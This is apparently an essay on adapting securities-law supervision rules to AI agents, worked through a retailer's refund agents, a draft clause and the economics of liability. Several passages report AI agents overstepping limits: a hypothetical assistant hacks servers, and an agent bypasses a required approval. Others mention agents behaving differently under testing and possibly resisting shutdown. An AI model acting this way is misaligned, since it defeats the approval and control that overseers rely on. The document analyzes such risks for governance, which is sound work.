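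The report warns that agents can drift beyond their intended scope and that made-up information can lead to further errors. The second risk grows quickly with the length of a task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and no one corrects its mistakes, it will complete a 20-step task without error only about 82 percent of the time. A person who checks the tenth step can stop some errors from spreading, but only if the agent has recorded what it did.

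Almazora reports that FINRA's suggested practices include narrow access to the firm's systems, detailed logs of the agent's activity, and clear authority to shut it down. FINRA also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, making payments or modifying accounts. This restriction would stop an agent from changing the teacher's address, however convincing the thief's e-mail was. Firms that followed every suggestion also couldn't use the trade-execution agents that Ruppert had described eleven months earlier. The advice on shutdown authority addresses one of the gaps the SEC found at Knight.

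### Which parts are binding

FINRA has said that its 2024 notice, its 2026 report and Ruppert's post create no new legal requirements. The 2026 report states that it does not require firms to adopt any practice that goes beyond existing rules. Almazora also describes the 2027 practices as suggestions. The binding rules predate any firm's use of AI agents and include Section 15(b)(4)(E), Rule 3110, Rule 2210, the SEC's record-keeping rules and, for orders sent to a market, the Market Access Rule.

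A control can therefore be mandatory for one agent and optional for another. A firm must set automatic limits on orders if its agent trades on an exchange, but the authority to shut down an agent that only writes e-mails is a suggested practice. SEC rules require the firm to keep the agent's message to the teacher for at least three years as business correspondence. FINRA suggests storing the prompt and model version, although a prompt could sometimes be a business record too.

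Some lawyers read the guidance as more demanding than its wording. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) concluded that FINRA expects firms to be increasingly vigilant and to revise their written procedures where necessary. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argued that a firm's obligations change materially once an AI system can act as well as generate content. Strictly, the obligations stay the same, but the firm has to do more to meet them. The lawyers' caution still makes sense, because if an agent harms customers and the firm kept no logs, an examiner will ask why it ignored published advice that was easy to follow. "Reasonably designed" is broad enough that the answer could affect whether the firm is found to have met the standard.

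FINRA could make some of these practices compulsory by amending its rules. FINRA's *Notices* lists none published between mid-January and December 1, 2026, with AI in the title. The closest is the July proposal on communications, which would relax a requirement, not add one. FINRA had not adopted that proposal by December 1, though it had adopted a separate change to the same rule, on projections of investment performance.

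The SEC came closer to writing a rule for AI in 2023, when it proposed that firms eliminate or neutralize certain conflicts of interest in their use of predictive technology, including AI. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Its examiners are still interested in AI, and Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reports that they will look at "super intelligence threats" over the coming year. Examination priorities indicate what the SEC is likely to ask about, but they do not add legal requirements.

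Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, found that firms were using AI more than ever but that few had clear policies on human oversight. A brokerage firm that already lets an AI agent deal with customers could breach FINRA Rule 3110 by lacking such a policy, even if neither the SEC nor FINRA ever writes a rule about AI.

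## What a reasonable-supervision rule for AI agents would look like

Most companies that run AI agents are not brokerage firms, so FINRA cannot discipline them for poor supervision, and the defense in Section 15(b)(4)(E) does not protect them. A legislature could write a similar rule for these companies, but it would have to rework the parts of the statute that assume a human being committed the violation.

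Nobody seems to have published a proposal to adapt the securities defense in this way, though several scholars have proposed standards that overlap with it. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that people should be liable if they fail to take due care in supervising or training an AI program and it harms someone, and that using an AI agent instead of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, starts from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which makes a principal liable for negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising a human agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under both proposals a company's liability could depend on how much care it took, but neither offers a safe harbor that would let the company know in advance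 how much is enough.

A philosophical paper, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), comes closer to the logic of the defense. Someone who delegates work to an agent that handles dozens of items an hour gives up control over each one. On the paper's account, the right question afterwards is whether she gave the agent the right priorities and whether her "inspection and revision" were in proportion to the risks, and it makes no sense to ask whether she foresaw the particular message that did the harm. This is a theory of moral responsibility, and a legal rule has to be more specific.

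Suppose an online retailer of household goods uses 40 AI agents to decide customers' refund claims, about 6,000 a day. An employee named Lind oversees them. The payment system holds any claim above $500 until she approves the agent's decision, whether that decision is to pay or refuse. She also checks a random 2 percent of decisions, reads complaints, and gets an alert if any agent refuses more than 20 percent of its claims in a day.

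### Replacing the predicate violation

The SEC could charge Ruiz with failing to supervise Keane only because Keane had broken the securities laws. Keane meant to deceive the retired teacher, but if a refund agent tells a customer something false, there may be no person who meant to deceive anyone. The lawyer Joe Hall argues in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* that securities liability depends on attributing conduct to people and assessing their intent and control.

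A court could look for the missing intent in whoever programmed the agent. A Singapore court did something similar in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading programs had exchanged two cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a technical fault. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, wrote with a group of lawyers, describes the case. The majority asked what the winning side's programmer had known when writing the program, found that the programmer had not known of any mistake, and held the trades binding. This approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but an AI agent may make choices that its programmer never considered. A company could then escape liability because its agent had behaved unexpectedly.

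The minority in *Quoine* asked instead whether a reasonable trader would have regarded the result as a mistake. A test of this kind works better for agents. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) discusses agents' actions that "would be illegal if performed by humans", and a supervision rule could similarly define the predicate as an act that would have been unlawful if a human employee with the same information had done it. Suppose a clerk with the retailer's returns policy on the screen tells a customer that the policy excludes her kettle, when it plainly does not. The clerk has made a false statement and had every means of knowing it was false, so the same message from an agent would also count as a predicate.

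For laws that require intent, Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional under a particular law. Neither approach requires treating an agent as a legal person.

Because the rule ignores state of mind, an agent could never have the excuse that a clerk might have for misreading the policy in good faith. That may seem harsh, but Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human liberty and to avoid frightening people out of lawful conduct, and that today's programs have no liberty to protect. Lind does have liberty to protect, but the rule would charge her only with carelessness, and she could still answer that she had supervised the agent reasonably.

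Harm that no single act causes is harder to address. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that advanced agents may make rapid "micro-decisions" that are harmless individually but destructive together. For example, all 40 refund agents might resolve every doubtful claim against the customer. Each refusal would be defensible, but the retailer would refuse nearly everyone whose claim was less than perfect. The securities rules already treat churning as a single wrong, and a new rule could likewise treat a pattern of acts as the predicate if the law forbids the pattern. If human clerks could lawfully do the same thing, a supervision rule cannot help, and the legislature would have to prohibit the pattern itself.

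### Who the supervisor is

In an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that the law has dealt with nonhuman legal persons for two thousand years through human officeholders. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers all have people a court can find, question and replace. AI agents sometimes have no such person. A supervision rule could supply one by requiring each company to name a supervisor for every agent, as FINRA requires firms to do for every registered salesman.

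The rule also needs a test for cases in which the company named nobody, or named someone without real power. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews one scholar's proposal to identify the person behind an agent by their involvement, supervisory power and ability to control the agent directly. This resembles the SEC's broad test in the Gutfreund matter. The test should include authority a person has but does not use. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that if liability depended on the control people actually exercised, they could avoid it by leaving their programs alone.

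Lind meets the test because she can pause an agent or change what it may do, though only the supplier can retrain the underlying model. Some members of the Singapore group would expect a model's developer to test for general risks and the company deploying it to handle the risks of its own use. Others thought developers had the most control and should do more. A supervision rule could fit either view by making each party responsible for what it can change, but the retailer should not be able to blame its supplier for a fault that ordinary testing on refund claims would have revealed.

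Companies might name someone like Lind mainly to have someone to blame. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a scholar's concern that the human overseer will become a "liability sponge", absorbing responsibility for failures that no overseer could realistically prevent. The securities defense does not fully protect against this, since Ruiz could lose the safe harbor because of a poor system she had no power to change.

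A rule for AI agents could fix the problem by letting an individual employee rely on the second condition of the defense alone. Lind would then have a defense if she reasonably did the work the company gave her and followed up on any sign of trouble, however bad the company's system was. The company would still have to meet both conditions. It would also keep final responsibility for supervision, as a brokerage firm does, so it would gain little by naming a scapegoat.

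### Procedures and a system for applying them

The Singapore paper describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who tells her AI assistant to ask permission before any high-impact action. She then asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The assistant can't reach a file it needs because the company storing it is doing maintenance, so it hacks into the company's servers. According to its recorded reasoning, the assistant recognized that this was a high-impact action but did not wait for Alice, who was asleep, because the class might fill up.

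Members of the group also described a real incident in which an agent fixed a bug in a company's software. The head of engineering was supposed to approve the change before it went live, but was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the change.

Alice's instruction resembles one of the NASD's compliance guidelines, because it gave her no way to find out whether the agent was obeying it. Under a rule for AI agents, instructions to the agent alone should not count as supervisory procedures. The retailer's $500 limit is better because the payment system enforces it, whatever the agent decides. It works like the limits that stop an order before it reaches an exchange. The rest of the system would include tests before launch, random checks of real decisions, someone to read complaints, and a quick way to stop an agent.

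The company should also keep complete logs. Kolt points out that developers can design AI agents to produce detailed records of their activities automatically, which nobody can do with human agents. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for tort cases, would treat the log of exchanges between the user and the agent as the main evidence of where the work departed from what the user authorized. The log should record the agent's actions as well as its explanations, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision.

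This element's biggest weakness is that no settled industry practice yet defines "reasonable" for AI agents. The Singapore group agreed that too few safeguards would breach the duty of care, but found it hard to say how many are enough. In the Hayward case, Judge Mahony could ask what other brokerage firms had done in the early 1990s, but a judge hearing a case against the retailer would find that companies' practices vary widely and that most are only a year or two old.

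Congress did not define reasonable supervision in 1964 either, and the phrase became clearer as regulators applied it. But the securities industry had exchanges, the NASD and about twenty years of SEC decisions to draw on. With AI agents, the first companies charged would have to learn much of what the standard means from their own cases. A legislature could reduce this problem by naming a few basic controls that companies must have, such as logs and a way to stop the agent, and by requiring them to record before launch what they tested and why they chose their limits. A judge could then assess the company's reasoning at the time, relying less on hindsight.

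Tests before launch are not enough, because an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in use. Random checks of real decisions are less prone to this problem because the agent makes each decision before anyone selects it for checking, and nothing about the claim needs to look unusual.

### What is practicable for one person and 40 agents

If Lind spent two minutes on each of the 6,000 daily decisions, she would need 200 hours a day. That is a day's work for 25 employees working eight hours each, so the retailer would save little by using agents. Kolt quotes Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the "basic tautological challenge" of relying on people to monitor systems that exist to outperform them.

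Even the smaller job may be harder than it looks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies decades of research on automation to today's agents and argues that overseeing them makes people worse at it. A company therefore cannot assume that Lind will be as alert at her hundredth check as at her first. The paper also finds that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, although developers could design agents that are easier to oversee.

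The words "insofar as practicable" therefore have to excuse the retailer from full review, as FINRA excuses brokerage firms. But the retailer could also use them to justify doing very little. If it doubled the number of agents to 80 and kept Lind as the only supervisor, careful supervision would become less practicable, and the retailer could claim to owe less of it.

The rule should judge practicability from the company's position before it deployed the agents. The company could then have hired a second supervisor, run fewer agents, lowered the $500 limit or kept difficult claims for people. Brokerage firms disagreed in 1963 about how many salesmen one manager could supervise, but nobody concluded that a firm could assign five hundred to one manager and then use the manager's workload as a defense. How much more the company should have spent depends on weighing the cost against the harm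 prevented, as a firm does when deciding which trades to review.

Companies can make supervision more practicable without adding staff. The Singapore group discussed matching human involvement to risk, with people approving significant decisions and reviewing only the exceptions among routine ones. Approval steps can slow everything down, which gives companies a reason to remove them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests software that suspends only the steps that depend on the decision awaiting approval. While Lind considers a $700 refund, for instance, the agent could still arrange to collect the broken washing machine.

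The retailer could also use other AI agents to watch the first 40. Kolt considers this promising but possibly dangerous, because the monitoring agents have the same weaknesses and people may come to trust them too much. The monitoring agents could reasonably count as part of the system if the retailer tests them separately and Lind still checks a sample of what they approve.

Some agents may behave in ways that nobody can follow or stop in time by any affordable means. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU's oversight rules wrongly assume that people can understand an agent's behavior as it happens and that halting it is technically feasible. The phrase "insofar as practicable" avoids that assumption, but it shouldn't excuse a company that gave such an agent dangerous work, because it was practicable not to use the agent for that work.

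### What counts as a red flag

The last condition of the securities defense concerns signs that people are ignoring the procedures. It would be too narrow for AI agents, because an agent can make a serious error while everyone follows the procedures. A new rule should go further, as the SEC did in *Kolar*, and state explicitly that a supervisor loses the defense by ignoring reasonable cause to believe that the procedures are failing or that the agents are making a particular kind of error.

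For Lind, complaints would be the most familiar warning sign, especially if several describe the same mistake. Other signs are specific to software. An agent might repeatedly try an action that the payment system blocks, or start failing test claims it used to handle correctly. The supplier might announce that it has changed the model. Copies of one model can make the same mistakes, so one agent's error is some evidence that the other 39 could make it too. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) warns of correlated failures among institutions that use the same suppliers.

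After almost any loss, an investigator with complete logs will be able to find something that looks like a warning, as the SEC did with Knight's e-mails. If every odd log entry counted as a red flag, the defense would almost never succeed, and companies would have a reason to log less.

A fair rule would count only warnings that reached a person, or would have reached one under sensible alert settings. It would also take into account how many similar items the supervisor saw that day and what most of them turned out to mean. A company that switched off its alerts to keep Lind ignorant would gain nothing, because it would lack a reasonable system under the first condition. People could still dispute which settings were sensible, so the company should record why it set the alert level at 20 percent.

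### Correction instead of discipline

Ruiz's telephone calls were useful partly because they gave Keane a reason to behave. *Artificial Insider* (Manabat, 2026), a study of insider trading by AI systems, points out that AI systems don't face the social and moral pressure, lawsuits and prosecution that people face. Kolt adds that an AI agent's harmful act is often a failure of competence, which no threat of punishment would fix.

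Lind's 2 percent check should therefore get no credit for deterrence. It is useful only if it finds errors and someone acts on them. A system good enough for salesmen might not be enough for agents if much of its value came from the salesmen's fear of being caught.

On the other hand, the retailer can change its agents much more thoroughly than Ruiz's firm could change Keane. If it finds a mistake, it can search every past decision for similar ones, correct all 40 agents at once, and test the corrected version on old claims before using it again. A manager who warns a salesman has to wait to find out whether the warning worked. Since agents are so much easier to correct, the law can reasonably require faster correction, and a company that leaves a known error in place for a week has less excuse than a firm that takes a week to investigate an employee.

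A correction can cause further errors. When Knight's staff removed new code from seven servers, the faulty function started running on those servers too. The retailer should rerun all of its test claims after each change, including those unrelated to the error. Kolt also notes that stopping an agent that does important work may cause large losses, and that some agents may be able to resist being shut down. Both are reasons to test the method for stopping an agent before anyone needs to use it.

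### A draft clause

The following text illustrates how the pieces might fit together. It leaves out penalties, enforcement and much else that a real statute would need.

> *This rule is only an illustration.*
>
> (a) A person or company fails reasonably to supervise an AI agent if it has authority to limit, correct or stop the agent; the agent commits an act or pattern of acts that would be unlawful if committed by a human employee with the same information; and the person or company did not take reasonable care to prevent acts of that kind.
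>
> (b) A company has not failed reasonably to supervise if it proves that
>
> (1) before the act, it had written procedures, and a working system for applying them, that a competent person would have expected to prevent and detect acts of that kind, as far as practicable; and
>
> (2) it reasonably carried out its duties under those procedures, and had no reasonable cause to believe that the procedures were failing or that its agents were committing acts of that kind.
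>
> (c) An individual employee has not failed reasonably to supervise if the employee meets condition (b)(2) for the duties the company assigned.
>
> (d) What was practicable depends on what the company could have done before it chose how many agents to run and what to let them do.

The clause makes the company prove the defense, which settles a question Congress left open. The company has the logs, and an outsider may have no way to find out what happened without them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes another way to help injured people with this difficulty. If a model behaves much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, the injured person could take a negligence claim to a jury without further evidence of what the company did wrong.

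### Two equal losses with different results

On day 1, a customer asks the retailer for a refund on a $90 kettle that stopped working after she descaled it. The kettle's instructions recommend descaling. The agent that handles kitchen goods falsely tells her that descaling voids the guarantee and refuses her claim. It says the same to nine other customers that day, and the ten customers lose $900 in total.

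None of the retailer's controls catches the error. The claims are far below $500. The agent decides about 150 claims a day and usually refuses 15, so ten more refusals raise its refusal rate from 10 percent to about 17 percent, too little to trigger an alert. Lind checks her random sample of 120 decisions, which includes no kettle claims. Before launch, the retailer had tested the agents on 1,000 old claims and corrected the mistakes it found, but none of those claims mentioned descaling.

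Under the draft clause, the agent's statements count as a predicate violation, because a clerk with the policy on the screen would have had no excuse for making them. The defense could still cover both Lind and the retailer. A 2 percent random check had only about an 18 percent chance of including at least one of the ten bad decisions. For a 95 percent chance, Lind would have had to check about 26 percent of all decisions, or about 1,550 a day. At two minutes each, that would take 52 hours, the work of six or seven people. The expense would be hard to justify just to find a $900 error a little sooner, unless such errors happened almost every day.

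The retailer's defense could still fail. A regulator might argue that a simple program could have checked every stated reason for refusal against the returns policy. If such programs were cheap and reliable when the retailer launched its agents, the retailer would need a good explanation for not having one, even if its competitors had none either. Even if the defense succeeds, the retailer still owes the ten customers their refunds under the guarantee, because the defense covers only the charge of poor supervision.

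On day 3, two customers complain about the kettle. Lind sees around 20 complaints a day, mostly from customers whose claims the agents were right to refuse, so two would not mean much by themselves. But both customers quote the agent's statement about descaling, and Lind finds within a minute that the policy contains no such rule. She apologizes, refunds both customers and turns to the next complaint.

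On day 4, the agent refuses ten more kettle claims for the same reason. The customers lose another $900.

This time the defense fails. Lind had reasonable cause to believe that the agent was inventing a rule, and she left it running. She could have searched the logs for "descaling", which would have turned up the other eight customers. She could also have sent all kettle claims to a person until someone had corrected the agents. Together, these steps might have taken half an hour. She did not need to know why the agent had made the mistake. Like Kolar, she responded promptly but left the main question unanswered, which in her case was whether the agent would repeat the mistake.

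The retailer loses the defense too, because customers had sent it their complaints and it had chosen Lind to read them. The two losses are the same size and have the same cause, but by day 4 an easy response would have prevented the second one.

Small changes to the facts could alter the result. If Lind had sent all kettle claims to a person on day 3, and on day 4 an agent had told the owner of a coffee machine that descaling had voided the guarantee, Lind would have a much better argument. A regulator could still reply that the agents share a model and that she should have expected the same error with similar products.

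Lind's workload also matters. Her random checks take four hours a day. Approving 60 large claims at two minutes each and handling complaints at three minutes each would take another three hours, leaving one hour for alerts and anything unusual. If alerts had already filled that hour on day 3, and the retailer had given her nobody to pass the problem to, Lind might keep the defense under paragraph (c) while the retailer lost it, because its system could receive a warning but had no reliable way to act on one.

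### The institutions behind the securities standard

Even a well-drafted clause would lack much of what makes the securities standard work, because brokerage supervision relies on four supports that most businesses using AI agents have only in part.

| Support | In brokerage firms | For AI agents in most other businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed supervisors | A principal must qualify for the business he or she supervises | No general license, so a company may assign anyone |
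| Required records | SEC and FINRA rules set what a firm must keep and for how long | Agents can log nearly everything, but duties to keep the logs vary by country and industry |
| Inspections | Examiners visit firms, and firms inspect their own branches | No routine inspection of how companies supervise their agents |
| A body that writes detailed rules | FINRA writes them, under SEC oversight, and can discipline its members | Guidance from bodies such as IMDA, but no general body that can discipline companies |

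Brokerage firms that use AI agents have all four supports, although FINRA has so far added only suggestions about agents to its older rules.

The missing license is probably the least serious gap. The NASD warned that passing an exam does not make someone a good supervisor, and it is not yet clear what an exam on supervising AI agents should contain. Records are the easiest gap to fill, because the software can produce them at little cost. A legislature would mainly have to decide how long companies must keep the records and protect them from later changes, since otherwise the defense would depend on logs that the company could edit.

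Inspections would be harder to do without. FINRA can find a poor supervisory system before any customer loses money only because it has examiners and the right to send them. Kolt writes that people outside the leading AI companies have limited information about how agents work and what safety tests they have passed, and refers to proposals to give outside auditors more access. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, deals with oversight of the models themselves, which it describes as auditing them before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. None of this would show whether the retailer had given Lind enough time to read complaints.

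Without a body that writes detailed rules, courts and enforcement agencies would have to define "reasonable" one case at a time, after somebody had suffered a loss. Hall opposes this approach for securities law. In a later article, which Davis Polk summarizes, he calls for prompt action by Congress instead of the "trial-and-error enforcement" that regulators used with cryptocurrencies. But Congress could not easily write rules on alert settings and sample sizes, and any it wrote would soon be out of date. FINRA can revise such details in a notice, and it hears regularly from the firms that must follow them.

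A new rule would therefore work best at first in industries that already have examiners, such as banking and insurance, because the examiners could ask to see an agent's logs before anything went wrong. The retailer would more likely answer to a consumer-protection agency that learns of problems from complaints, and the agency would probably not hear of Lind until some time after day 4.

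## How the defense compares with strict liability and mandatory human oversight

A legislature could protect the retailer's customers without giving the retailer a defense. It could impose strict liability, which would make the retailer pay for every unlawful act of its refund agents, however carefully Lind watched them. Or it could require the retailer to have people oversee the agents, and penalize it for failing to do so even if no customer lost anything.

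Securities law combines strict liability, the reasonable-supervision defense and mandatory oversight. Ruiz's firm owes the teacher her losses because it employed Keane, however careful it was. It can raise the defense if the SEC charges it with poor supervision, and Rule 3110 requires it to supervise whether or not anyone has done wrong. A new law for AI agents could rely more heavily on any of the three, and each gives companies different incentives.

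### The best case for each design

Under strict liability, nobody has to decide how much supervision is reasonable, which is an advantage with AI agents because a judge has little settled practice to go by. The retailer knows how often its agents misread the returns policy and what a program to check their refusals would cost. A court doesn't need to know either figure, because a retailer that has to pay for every wrongful refusal will buy the program whenever it costs less than the refusals it prevents.

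Strict liability also affects how much a company uses agents. Suppose an agent saves the retailer $5 per claim over a clerk but, even when well supervised, causes $6 more harm. A retailer with a complete defense would use agents, because it would keep the $5 while its customers bore the $6. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would keep its clerks, because the added harm would exceed the savings. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, a law review article on how to structure companies' liability for their employees' wrongs, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) argue that only strict liability makes a firm consider the full social cost of its business in this way.

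The defense is easiest to justify for individuals. Lind can't check 6,000 decisions a day, and if she had to pay for every mistake, no sensible person would take her job at an ordinary salary. Fairness matters less for companies, because they can spread such losses over their prices. The better argument for companies is that a defense rewards them for looking for problems, which strict liability sometimes does not.

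Mandatory oversight is most useful where damages paid afterwards would do little good. Victims may never learn that anything went wrong, as when an AI system rejects a job application for a bad reason. The harm may also exceed what the company owns. A company worth $10 million that risks causing $1 billion of damage can lose only the $10 million, so strict liability gives it far too little reason to be careful. A regulator can enforce an oversight requirement before any harm occurs, by visiting the company and asking who is watching the agents.

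A company can obey a mandate for human oversight without achieving much. The retailer had a human overseer on day 4, when Lind left the agent inventing a rule about descaling, so it would have complied with a law that required only a human overseer. A better-drafted law would require the oversight to be effective, but someone would then have to decide how effective, which raises the question of what is reasonable again.

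### How strict liability can discourage monitoring

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish two kinds of precaution. Preventive measures make wrongdoing harder or less rewarding without changing the chance that the authorities find out. The retailer's $500 limit is mostly preventive, as is a pay scheme that does not reward salesmen for short-term profits. Policing measures make wrongdoing more likely to be discovered. They include recording brokers' telephone calls, investigating suspicions and reporting the findings.

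Strict liability encourages prevention, because a firm with fewer violations pays less. But it can discourage policing, which deters some violations and also creates evidence of the rest that the government can obtain by subpoena. If that evidence adds more to the firm's liability than deterrence saves, a firm that polices itself will pay more than one that does not.

Suppose a brokerage firm's salesmen commit 10 violations a year and the authorities detect 20 percent of them. The firm pays $1 million for each detected violation, so it expects to pay $2 million a year. A monitoring program would cost $1 million a year. It would reduce the violations to 8 and raise the detection rate to 50 percent, so the firm would pay for 4 violations instead of 2. Its total cost would rise to $5 million a year, so it would be better off not monitoring.

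A larger fine makes this worse. At $10 million per detected violation, the firm expects to pay $20 million without monitoring and $41 million with it. Monitoring would reduce the firm's fines only if it cut violations below four, because half of them would be detected and the firm already expects to be fined for two without monitoring. Strict liability can therefore work well where monitoring strongly deters violations. If the program cut violations from 10 to 3, the firm would pay fines for 1.5 violations on average instead of 2, and any fine above $2 million would make the program worth its cost.

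If proper monitoring is a complete defense, the firm in the original example switches to monitoring, because monitoring costs it $1 million and not monitoring costs it $2 million. But the firm then pays nothing for the 8 violations that still occur, so it has too little reason to prevent them in other ways or to ask whether that line of business is worth having.

Arlen and Kraakman would solve this with a "composite regime." The law sets a high penalty and reduces it for firms that monitor, but those firms still pay the harm divided by the chance of detection for each detected violation. If each violation costs customers $1 million and monitoring detects half of them, the reduced penalty is $2 million. A monitoring firm with eight violations then pays $2 million for each of the four detected, or $8 million in all, which equals the harm from all eight. The full penalty, $6 million in the table,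 has to be high enough that firms are better off monitoring.

| Rule | Firm's expected cost without monitoring | Expected cost with monitoring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million per detected violation, whatever care the firm took | $2 million | $5 million | Not monitoring |
| $1 million per detected violation, with a complete defense for monitoring | $2 million | $1 million | Monitoring |
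| $6 million per detected violation, reduced to $2 million for monitoring | $12 million | $9 million | Monitoring |

Securities law loosely resembles the last row, because good supervision can reduce a firm's penalty for a salesman's fraud without ending its liability. But nobody set the penalties by a calculation like this one, and a regulator would struggle to do so without knowing how many violations go undetected.

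A defense also makes a firm's threats more believable. Keane may know that the firm records his calls but doubt that anyone listens. Strict liability gives him some reason for that doubt, because listening could cost the firm money. If the firm would lose its defense by not listening, he has more reason to think someone is listening and to be careful.

That last benefit does not carry over to an AI agent that does not fear being caught. The rest of the argument still applies, because the logs that help a company find its agents' errors also help its customers' lawyers find them. In the kettle example, the retailer would have found the eight customers from day 1 who did not complain if it had searched its logs, and it owed them $720. Under strict liability alone, the retailer would still want to correct the agent to prevent future losses. But it could do that without looking for the eight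 customers, and it would save money if they never asked for what they were owed.

A legislature could deal with part of this problem by requiring companies to keep complete logs, so that they could not choose to have no evidence. Requiring them to actively look for problems in those logs is harder. The economic argument for a defense is strongest for this kind of work, because a company can easily do it badly and an outsider would struggle to specify what doing it well involves.

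All of this assumes that judges can recognize good monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman accept that firms will monitor too little if courts set the standard too low and too much if they set it too high. They still prefer a monitoring duty over traditional strict liability for getting firms to monitor, because even a badly specified duty produces some monitoring, while strict liability may produce none.

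### The risk of paper compliance

The main objection to the defense is that a company can satisfy a judge without reducing its violations. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues that companies can easily imitate the outward signs of an effective compliance program, and that courts and regulators have difficulty judging whether a program works, especially after the fact. She examined several fields in which American law reduces a company's liability if it has such a program. One was the sentencing of organizations, where the test in the federal guidelines included whether a program was "reasonably designed, implemented, and enforced", nearly the wording of the securities rules. She found little evidence that the programs reduced misconduct and a growing body of evidence that they did not.

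She expects the law to be a weaker deterrent to companies that profit from breaking it, because they can cheaply buy protection in the form of manuals and training. Honest companies would have to buy the same manuals and training, whether or not these help, because otherwise they would face harsh treatment when an employee eventually broke the law.

The brokerage example shows when a fake compliance program would save the firm money. Suppose the firm can spend $200,000 on a manual and a reviewer who approves everything, and that this changes neither the number of violations nor the chance of detection. If the defense is complete, a firm that really monitors spends $1 million and owes no fines. A firm with the fake program spends $200,000, plus an expected $2 million in fines if the judge rejects the defense. The fake program is therefore cheaper if judges accept it more than 60 percent of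 the time. If the fine were $3 million per violation, they would have to accept it more than about 87 percent of the time.

The composite rule in the table does worse on this test, because a firm that honestly monitors still pays $8 million for the violations it uncovers. Under that rule, the fake would be cheaper if judges accepted it more than 40 percent of the time. Raising the full penalty from $6 million to $20 million per violation would bring that threshold back up to about 87 percent. Higher penalties for firms that judges reject can therefore compensate for judges who are sometimes fooled, but honest firms that are wrongly rejected would pay them too.

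Krawiec counts Arlen and Kraakman among the supporters of the guidelines' approach. They did favor reducing penalties for firms that monitor, but they also criticized the guidelines for giving companies poor incentives to monitor, investigate and report. They disagree with Krawiec mainly about how well outsiders can judge a program. In a later article, *Organizational Misconduct*, Krawiec describes American law as already a composite regime and argues that any such regime is likely to fail because courts and agencies know too little about which programs work.

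The securities defense has some protection against this because it requires a working system as well as a manual. Kolar lost his case even though nobody challenged his firm's procedures. FINRA's examiners can also inspect a firm's system before anything goes wrong, when the firm has had no chance to tidy its account of what it did. Krawiec's criticism also covers a broad category that includes codes of conduct, which resemble the compliance guidelines that the NASD distinguished from supervision. Her evidence is less damaging to a hard limit on orders, which works whether or not the firm's staff believe in the limit.

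Outsiders may find it easier to judge the supervision of AI agents than the supervision of salesmen. An auditor could draw 300 refund decisions at random from the retailer's logs and decide each one again. If the retailer claimed that its agents wrongly refused 1 percent of claims and the auditor found 30 bad refusals, the quality of the manual would hardly matter. An auditor could check Keane's conversations this way only if the firm had recorded them. But AI also makes supervision easier to fake, since a language model can write a convincing set of procedures and a year of review notes in an afternoon. A legislature that adopted the defense should therefore make it depend on samples like the auditor's wherever possible, and give little weight to such documents.

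### Evidence from finance

Firms' misconduct records differ more than one might expect if the securities rules made every firm supervise well. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7 percent of financial advisers in the United States had records of misconduct, and that the share was above 15 percent at some of the largest firms. About a third of the advisers with records were repeat offenders, and some firms persistently engaged in misconduct while others had clean records.

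In their data, which covered 2005 to 2015, about half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct. According to Egan and colleagues' 2016 draft, 44 percent of those found new jobs in financial services, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. This higher risk supports FINRA's view that a firm should watch an employee with a bad history more closely than the others.

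These figures don't isolate the effect of supervision. A firm with a high rate may supervise badly, sell riskier products, hire people other firms have dismissed, or detect more of its employees' misconduct.

In 2012, the Dodd-Frank Act moved investment advisory firms managing between $25 million and $100 million from the SEC to state regulators, which allowed a better test of outside oversight. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compared customer complaints at 2,089 firms that moved with those at 4,683 firms that stayed with the SEC and managed less than $1 billion. The data covered about 90,000 individual advisers from 2009 to 2014.

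This difference-in-differences design measures whether the gap in complaint rates between the two groups changed when one of them changed regulators. A simple comparison of before and after would be misleading because complaints were falling across the sample as the crisis receded. On average, about 107 of every 10,000 advisers received a complaint in a given year. After the move, the rate at the transferred firms rose by 30 to 40 per 10,000 relative to the firms that stayed, or 30 to 40 percent of the average.

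Charoenwong and colleagues concluded from the rise in complaints that weaker oversight had led advisers to treat clients worse. If complaints had risen because state regulators were better at encouraging customers to come forward, the increase should have been largest in states with well-funded regulators, but it was larger where regulators had less funding. It was also larger for firms farther from their regulator, and it came mostly from firms with less sophisticated clients. They warned that the size of the effect is only suggestive, because the SEC had fewer firms to examine after the move and may have watched the remaining ones more closely.

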